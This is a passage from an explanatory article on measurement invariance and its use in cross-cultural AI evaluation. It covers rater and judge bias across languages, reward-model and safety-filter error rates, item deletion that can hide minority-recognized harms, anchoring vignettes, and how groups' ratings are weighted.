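In the earlier AI assistant example, group B's only lower rating was for "trustworthy". An analyst who lets that item differ between the groups finds no difference between the latent means, while one who fits all four items finds that B's mean is 0.29 lower. Robitzsch and Lüdtke regard both as defensible definitions of the difference and doubt that an analyst with only a few items can show which is right. They also criticize partial invariance because it can mean comparing Poland with Germany on one set of items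 and with Austria on another.

This argument is persuasive if the lower rating reflects the construct, for instance because people in B trust the assistant less. It is much less persuasive if the rating is lower because a translator chose the wrong word, since the average would then include a translation error. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that translations must be equivalent, but they object to letting a statistical test decide which items to discard without evidence about what those items mean.

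Bratt shows that the choice of method sometimes makes little practical difference. He used answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Three items measured trust in other people and three measured trust in political institutions. Neither set reached scalar invariance across countries, but simple country averages correlated at 0.983 or higher with scores from the invariance-alignment method in every round.

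The agreement between the simple averages and the corrected scores suggests that the correction is small. It cannot show that either set is right, because both use the same answers and share any bias that affects all the items. The simple averages made differences look more certain than the corrected scores did. For trust in other people, two countries' confidence intervals overlapped in 3.0 to 5.5 per cent of comparisons with simple averages and in 4.7 to 8.4 per cent with corrected scores.

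The two methods sometimes agreed much less on changes within one country. For political trust in Belgium, they correlated at only 0.786 over time. Bratt therefore recommends using simple averages to describe groups, but not for more advanced analyses, and recommends checking them against other methods.

Random errors cancel out when researchers combine many answers, as Welzel's side also argues in defense of country averages, but a systematic error stays the same size however many people take part. If a translation lowers every rating by half a point, adding raters makes the average more precise but leaves it half a point too low.

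### Invariance without comparability

Bratt's data also include a natural experiment on whether passing the tests is enough to make scores comparable. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered when interviewers returned, with no such fall in the countries that kept interviewers. People probably express more trust when an interviewer is listening, so the scores from that round are not comparable between the two sets of countries.

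The invariance-alignment method did not detect the problem. Among 23 countries that took part in three consecutive rounds, the share of parameters that differed between countries was lowest in the affected round:

| | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Trust in political institutions | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

A likely explanation is that the interviewer's absence lowered all the answers together, which looks the same as a real fall in trust. The harsher raters in the helpfulness example passed the scalar test for the same reason. A company could have this problem if its raters work beside a supervisor in one country and alone at home in another.

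Bratt cites critics who deny that invariance establishes comparability, including the statistician Raykov, who argues that invariance within factor analysis does not guarantee that a scale measures comparable constructs in every group. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024) defends the tests with five experiments. In one, some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. A useful test should distinguish those two questionnaires, but a test that does may still miss a change like the interviewer's absence.

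### Equal predictions from a biased score

Checking for bias by testing whether a score predicts an outcome equally well in each group can mislead developers, as Roger Millsap showed in 1997. Borsboom reports that when two groups differ in their latent means, a test that predicts an outcome identically in both must generally be biased, so an unbiased test will usually fail this check.

Suppose a reward model scores how helpful replies are in English and Spanish. True helpfulness averages 0 in English and 1 in Spanish, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The reward model's score is true helpfulness plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1, so it measures helpfulness the same way in both languages. A developer checks whether the score predicts users' satisfaction, which depends only on true helpfulness and chance.

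Half the variation in the scores is error, so the best prediction lies halfway between a reply's score and the average for its language:

predicted satisfaction = language average + ½ × (score − language average)

For a reply that scores 1, the prediction is 0.5 in English and 1 in Spanish. The English prediction is lower because English replies are usually less helpful, so a high score is more likely to be inflated by error. The developer sees that Spanish replies satisfy users more than English replies with the same score, and may wrongly conclude that the reward model is biased against Spanish.

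To make equal scores predict equal satisfaction, the developer would have to add a point to every Spanish score, but then a Spanish reply would score one point higher than an equally helpful English one. This conflict disappears only if replies in the two languages are equally helpful on average or the scores contain no error.

Accuracy on pairs of replies would not reveal the added point either, because a reward model that adds it to all Spanish replies still ranks each Spanish pair the same way. The bias would matter when the developer compares average scores between languages, or uses the reward model to choose between a Spanish and an English reply.

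Error rates have a similar problem, as *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2008) explains. *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) corrected and generalized some of its results. Suppose a filter scores harm instead of helpfulness, with the same averages and errors as the reward model. A reply is harmful if its true value exceeds 1, and the filter blocks it if its score exceeds 1. The filter catches 75 per cent of harmful Spanish replies but only 68 per cent of harmful English ones. It lets through 75 per cent of harmless Spanish replies and 84 per cent of harmless English ones. The filter measures harm the same way in both languages, and the error rates differ only because Spanish replies are more harmful on average.

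### Two individuals with the same score

Scalar invariance implies that people with the same latent value have the same expected score. But an evaluator who has only the scores has to infer equal latent values from equal scores. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that scalar invariance does not justify this inference for total scores.

The result depends on omega, the share of the variation in total scores that comes from the latent variable. When omega is the same in both groups, two individuals with equal scores differ in their expected latent values by

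(1 − omega) × difference between the group means

Suppose an auditor compares a model tested in English with one tested in Thai, and both get the same safety score. The benchmark has scalar invariance and an omega of 0.8 in both languages, but models are on average half a standard deviation less robust in Thai. The expected robustness of the model tested in Thai is then 0.1 standard deviations lower (0.2 × 0.5). With a less reliable benchmark (omega of 0.5), the difference is 0.25 standard deviations.

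If omega differs between groups, the size of the error also depends on the score. Sočan illustrates this with a ten-item resilience questionnaire that had passed the scalar test between people with more and less education. The more educated group had a latent mean 0.34 standard deviations higher and a lower omega (0.79 against 0.84). Comparisons were fair at a score of about 33 out of 40. Below that, a more educated person was likely to be more resilient than a less educated person with the same score. Sočan tentatively treats a bias of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the bias exceeded that only at scores of 12 or lower.

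An evaluator could correct for this by using the group averages, but would then be marking down a model or rater because of how others in the group performed. A more reliable test avoids much of this dilemma, because the error shrinks towards zero as omega approaches 1.

### Comparisons that both sides accept

Borsboom defends invariance testing but does not think every violation matters. *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) discusses a test of cognitive impairment given to English and Spanish speakers. Five teams used different methods to look for biased items in the same data. They agreed on only nine of the 21 items, finding five sound and four biased. One biased item asks patients to repeat "no ifs, ands, or buts", which is harder to say than its Spanish translation. Other items favoured English speakers, and the biases almost exactly cancelled out in the total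 score.

The group averages were therefore comparable even though some items were not. Removing the four items that all the teams considered biased could have made the comparison worse by upsetting the balance. Borsboom concludes that researchers should always investigate invariance before comparing averages, but that they don't always need to find it. Bratt, who starts from the critics' side, also wants the tests to remain routine in cross-cultural research.

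The size of the bias relative to the difference of interest is what matters for averages. If the difference is much larger than any plausible bias, critics who compare simple averages and defenders who correct them will reach the same conclusion.

Rankings within one group are also relatively safe. If raters in one country are all harsher by the same amount, they will still put a set of replies in the right order. Borsboom adds the condition that the source of the bias must not vary within the group. For example, if ratings depend partly on how well people read English, differences in fluency among raters in the same country can distort comparisons there too. Evaluators can check whether a relationship has the same direction in several countries, but comparing its strength is riskier, because a less reliable score makes any relationship look weaker.

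Decisions about individuals need the most care, because biases that cancel out in a group's average can still lead to the wrong diagnosis for a particular patient. Borsboom considers invariance a necessary condition for fair selection. *The Mismeasure of Culture* objects mainly to extending that standard from individuals to the comparison of cultures. On either view, a company should still check for invariance before it dismisses raters for unusually harsh scores.

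## What evaluators can do when invariance fails

A failed invariance test rarely makes a whole study useless. It rules out some comparisons and leaves others, depending on which step failed. Suppose raters in several countries have scored the same assistants. The developer's options are roughly these:

| What failed | What the developer can still report | What the developer should drop |
|---|---|---|
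| Configural invariance | Separate results for each country, one type of harm at a time | Any overall score meant to cover all the countries |
| Metric invariance | Which assistant scores higher within one country | Comparisons between countries of averages, correlations or the size of an improvement |
| Scalar invariance | Correlations with other variables, and the size of an improvement in each country | Rankings of countries by average score, and a single pass mark for all of them |

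When configural invariance fails, the usual repair is to divide the construct into narrower ones and test each separately, as researchers did when they split support for military AI into lethal and non-lethal uses. Leaving out the countries that don't fit also improves the statistics, but Bratt warns that this can amount to tailoring the data to the theory. He suggests using the data from those countries to check whether a relationship between two constructs still appears where the items work differently.

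When metric invariance fails, the analyst looks for the items whose loadings differ, then lets those loadings vary between groups or replaces the items in the next round. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022) doubt that equal loadings are enough even for comparing correlations between countries. The relationship between an individual item and a variable such as education may differ between countries, so the analyst has to test for that too.

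Analysts have more ways to repair a scalar failure. If one or two items are responsible, they can accept partial invariance and compare latent means instead of raw totals. If the groups agree on where harm begins but not on where "severe" begins, merging the upper answer categories may help. Sachdeva and Boudol merged categories to calibrate their hate-speech scale, reducing the questions about violence and genocide to two answers each. With dozens of groups, analysts often use approximate methods, as *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) did after scalar invariance failed.

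Robitzsch and Lüdtke prefer to keep all the items and treat their shifts as a source of uncertainty. They regard the items as a sample from a larger pool, so a different selection would have produced a somewhat different gap between countries. For the Rasch model, the size of this *linking error* is

linking error = standard deviation of d / √(number of items)

where d is an item's shift between groups. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the linking error is 0.16 with ten prompts and 0.05 with a hundred. Suppose the ordinary sampling error is 0.05. With ten prompts, the combined error is √(0.05² + 0.16²), or 0.17, and the margin of error grows from about a tenth of a logit to a third. Hiring more raters does not reduce the linking error, but adding prompts does. The formula assumes that the shifts average zero across the pool, so it does not cover a translator who softens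 every violent request.

### Finding the cause

The right remedy depends on why the items differ, but the analyst must first find out which items really differ, because a large shift in one item can create apparent shifts in others. Hagquist and Andrich demonstrate this in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, using eight questions about complaints such as headaches and low mood, answered by 11,068 Swedish pupils. A first test flagged five questions as working differently for girls and boys. Hagquist and Andrich then adjusted for the worst one, stomach ache, and repeated the test, continuing one question at a time. This process cleared the questions about sleep and backache but flagged the one about irritability, which had passed the first test.

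Repeating the test on new data also helps. Bratt examined 12 countries that took part in every round of the European Social Survey and found that which items failed varied considerably from round to round.

It makes sense to check the translation first because this takes little work. Native speakers can read the flagged items mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. If they find a fault, the evaluator should have the item retranslated and collect new answers. If the shift then disappears, the translation probably caused it.

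**The judge** comes next if a language model graded the replies. Native speakers grade a sample in each language, which gives the judge's miss rate (the share of unsafe replies it accepts) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe replies it flags). The evaluator can then recalibrate the result:

correct rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier Swahili example, the judge labelled 18 per cent of replies as unsafe, missed a quarter of the unsafe ones and raised no false alarms. The corrected rate is 0.18 / 0.75, or 24 per cent. If native speakers had estimated the miss rate from 100 unsafe replies, that estimate would be uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way, and the corrected rate could be from about 22 to 27 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent for English.

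**The raters' understanding of the question** is harder to check. The evaluator can ask a few raters from each group to restate the question in their own words and point to the part of the reply that decided their answer. If some were judging rudeness and others danger, the question needs rewording in every language, perhaps with a definition and examples. Ratings collected under the new wording may not be comparable with the old ones.

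**A difference in values** becomes the most likely explanation if the translation is accurate, local people agree with the judge, and raters in both groups understand the question the same way. The evaluator should then report the groups' results separately, because there is no error to correct. This conclusion is less certain than a finding of mistranslation, since it depends on ruling out the alternatives, and an item can fail invariance for several reasons at once.

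### Deleting items can delete harms

Deleting every item that shows DIF is quicker, but it can remove the harms that only one group recognizes. Suppose raters judge ten replies from assistant X, and 80 per cent of the raters belong to a majority and 20 per cent to a religious minority. Two of the replies repeat, as if it were a harmless joke, an old rumour that has led to attacks on the minority. Few outsiders know its history, so 10 per cent of the majority call these replies unsafe, compared with 70 per cent of the minority. For each of the other eight replies, the figure is 10 per cent in both groups. Assistant Y gives the same eight replies but leaves the rumour out of the other two, and 10 per cent of each group call each of its ten replies unsafe. If evaluators deleted the two items that show DIF, X and Y would have identical ratings.

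| Share of "unsafe" ratings | All ten replies | After deleting two |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant X, majority raters | 10% | 10% |
| Assistant X, minority raters | 22% | 10% |
| Assistant X, all raters | 12.4% | 10% |
| Assistant Y, all raters | 10% | 10% |

The eight remaining items show no DIF, and the gap between the groups has disappeared. The two assistants also look equally safe, although X still spreads the rumour.

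The usual statistical methods make this mistake more likely because they assume that faults are rare. A benchmark written for the general public will probably contain only a few items about harms that one minority recognizes and others miss, so those items will stand out. An evaluator looking for culturally sensitive content would want to find such items.

*The trade-off between model fit, invariance, and validity* (2020) describes two alternatives to deleting an item: keeping it as it is, or splitting it into a separate item for each group. Splitting retains more information about individual raters than deletion does, but has much the same effect on the gap between groups. In the example, splitting the two items would absorb the minority's objections into the item parameters, and the model would estimate equal latent means.

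Hagquist and Andrich found a less extreme version of this effect. Girls reported more problems than boys, by 0.578 logits, and splitting four questions reduced the gap by 38 per cent. If some of the stomach aches were period pain, an analyst might reasonably exclude that pain from a measure of psychosomatic problems. But if girls had more stomach aches caused by stress, splitting the question would hide something the questionnaire was meant to measure. Hagquist and Andrich therefore consider splitting justified only when the cause of the DIF is irrelevant to the construct.

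Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to deleting items on statistical grounds alone. They point out that researchers don't remove pupils from a study because their answers fail to fit the model, and they see no reason to treat items differently. Until 2012, PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, followed a similar policy, ignoring item differences between countries unless they came from a technical problem such as a translation error. Since 2015 it has used fit statistics to decide which items to treat as different in a particular country, a change that Robitzsch and Lüdtke criticize.

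The choice of method does not always change the results much. *Monitoring Countries in a Changing World* defines the construct as a large set of items and allows a different statistical model in each country. This approach fitted PISA's reading data better than the official method but produced nearly identical country rankings.

### Reporting the gap both ways

A sensitivity analysis shows whether the choice matters in a particular study. The simplest version is to calculate the gap between groups twice, once with the suspect items and once without them. For assistant X, the gap is 12 percentage points with all ten replies and zero without the two about the rumour. The evaluator should publish both figures and describe the two replies, so that readers can decide whether those replies belong in the score. If leaving them out had only reduced the gap from 12 to 11 points, the choice would hardly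 have affected the conclusion.

The evaluator can also score each rater both ways and plot one score against the other, as *My best items don't fit!* (Rasch Measurement Transactions, 2004) recommends for test takers. Raters far from the diagonal have scores that depend on the suspect items. In the example, most of these raters would belong to the minority.

Evaluators can also compare two statistical models to see how much wrongly assuming full invariance would change their results. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) estimates differences between racial groups using anchor items, then fits a second model that treats every item as invariant.

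Refitting a model for each item is slow when there are many items. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* proposes a shortcut, EPC-interest, which uses a single fitted model to estimate how much the estimated gap between groups would change if the analyst released one constraint. In a simulation with 500 people per group, the true gap was 0.2, but a faulty intercept raised the average estimate to 0.307. EPC-interest predicted a change of −0.112, close to the −0.107 needed. When the fault was much larger, it predicted −0.349 instead of the −0.301 needed. EPC-interest is useful because a model's overall fit does not show how much a fault affects the gap.

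### Planning the data collection

Many of these checks are impossible unless the evaluator planned for them. Raters should answer at least four questions about the same construct, each with several answer options rather than yes or no. For perceived harm, the evaluator might ask how harmful the reply is, how dangerous it would be to follow, how acceptable it would be to publish, and how worried the rater would be if a friend received it.

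All groups also need to rate a common set of replies, to which each country can add local examples.

The number of raters needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. If 20 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would call a reply unsafe, a study needs about 80 raters in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing many replies at once requires more raters. With a fixed budget, evaluators may therefore do better to collect many ratings of a few dozen replies than a few ratings of a thousand.

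Finally, the evaluator should record each rater's country and language separately and avoid XL-SafetyBench's design, which paired each country with a single language. For example, the evaluator could randomly assign bilingual raters in Kenya to a Swahili or an English version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them would come from the language version.

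### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical case that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real ones. Suppose raters judge two vignettes for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. In the mild case, a chatbot's recipe ruins a meal. In the serious one, a chatbot tells a user to double a dose of heart medicine, and the user ends up in hospital. Three raters then judge a real reply:

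| | Mild case | Serious case | Real reply | Position of the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between the two cases |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between the two cases |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 4 | Level with the serious case |

Ben gave the reply a higher number than Ana did, but he also gave both vignettes higher numbers, so both place the reply in the same position relative to the vignettes. Chloe gave the reply the same number as Ben but considers it worse. The analyst replaces the original ratings with these positions. Two vignettes allow five positions: below the mild case, level with it, between the two cases, level with the serious case, and above the serious case.

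Researchers developed the method for surveys in which people rate themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, describes a test of it on ratings of eyesight. An eye chart showed that people in Slovakia saw better than people in China, but their own ratings suggested the opposite. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two countries in the same order as the eye chart.

The method assumes *response consistency*, which means that a person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes and the real case. It also assumes *vignette equivalence*, which means that everyone understands a vignette as showing the same level of the construct. If response consistency holds only roughly, the correction can still help, as long as the remaining bias is smaller than the original bias.

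*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) examined the method using pupils' ratings of how much support their mathematics teachers gave in 64 countries and regions. Correcting the ratings generally brought the scale closer to scalar invariance. It also changed the ranking considerably. The top five included Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan before the correction, and Shanghai, Hong Kong and Macao afterwards. But the share of pupils who rated at least one vignette in the wrong order ranged from 11 per cent in Russia to 63 per cent in Albania, and these pupils tended to have lower mathematics scores. Albania's fall in the ranking is therefore hard to interpret. He and colleagues also criticize the vignettes for mainly describing homework, which the questions about support barely mentioned.

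Vignette equivalence has often failed in health surveys. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested vignettes from World Health Organization surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries, along with similar ones from another survey. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but people in different countries and social groups understood the same vignette as showing different levels of health. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that response consistency and vignette equivalence both failed between eight countries in Africa and Asia, although vignette equivalence held within some of them.

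Vignette equivalence is an even stronger assumption for harm ratings, because people's values affect how harmful they find a hypothetical case. If one group considers both chatbot cases worse because it expects more of machines, the correction will remove a real difference in values as though it were a habit of giving high ratings. Evaluators should choose vignettes with concrete consequences that people everywhere are likely to judge alike and, before using them, interview raters from each group about them.

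The guide recommends asking about the real case before the vignettes and presenting them in random order. Its global surveys usually had five to seven vignettes per question. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a smaller study, used four vignettes for a five-point scale, placing one between each pair of neighbouring answers.

### Keeping every rating

Developers who train models on human feedback could also keep all the ratings instead of settling disagreements first. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared these approaches. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's replies to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five replies on five dimensions (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers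 then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in different ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score how toxic the models' new replies were:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

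Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which also hides who disagreed, did almost as well. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting minority objections influence the training label, rather than from preserving the disagreement. The amount of training data also differed, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies and training only on full agreement left very little data.

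These results do not test measurement invariance. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Ali and colleagues attribute such gaps to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate harm. The same gap could appear if men and women used the rating scale differently, and an analyst cannot distinguish the two explanations with only one question per dimension. The data also cannot support comparing single replies between countries, since each reply had an average of only 3.1 raters across both. Keeping every rating preserves minority views, but it also preserves any translation errors and response habits. The experiment does show that majority voting can discard information that would have made a model less toxic, at least as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

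### Deciding how much each group counts

Even when scores are perfectly comparable, the evaluator must still decide how to combine the groups. Suppose the ratings of assistant X have been confirmed as comparable, and 10 per cent of the majority's ratings and 22 per cent of the minority's are "unsafe". A regulator allows at most 15 per cent. If each group counts in proportion to its share of the population, the combined figure is 12.4 per cent and the assistant passes. If the groups count equally, the figure is 16 per cent and the assistant fails. It also fails if the regulator requires every group to be within the limit.

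Choosing between these rules is a political decision about whose objections should count and how much. The regulator should make it before seeing the scores, because otherwise anyone with an interest in the result can argue for the rule that favours them.

Reweighting the groups cannot make their scores comparable. If the minority's 22 per cent came from a mistranslated question, counting the groups equally would raise the minority's weight from 20 to 50 per cent, and the translation error would affect the result two and a half times as much.
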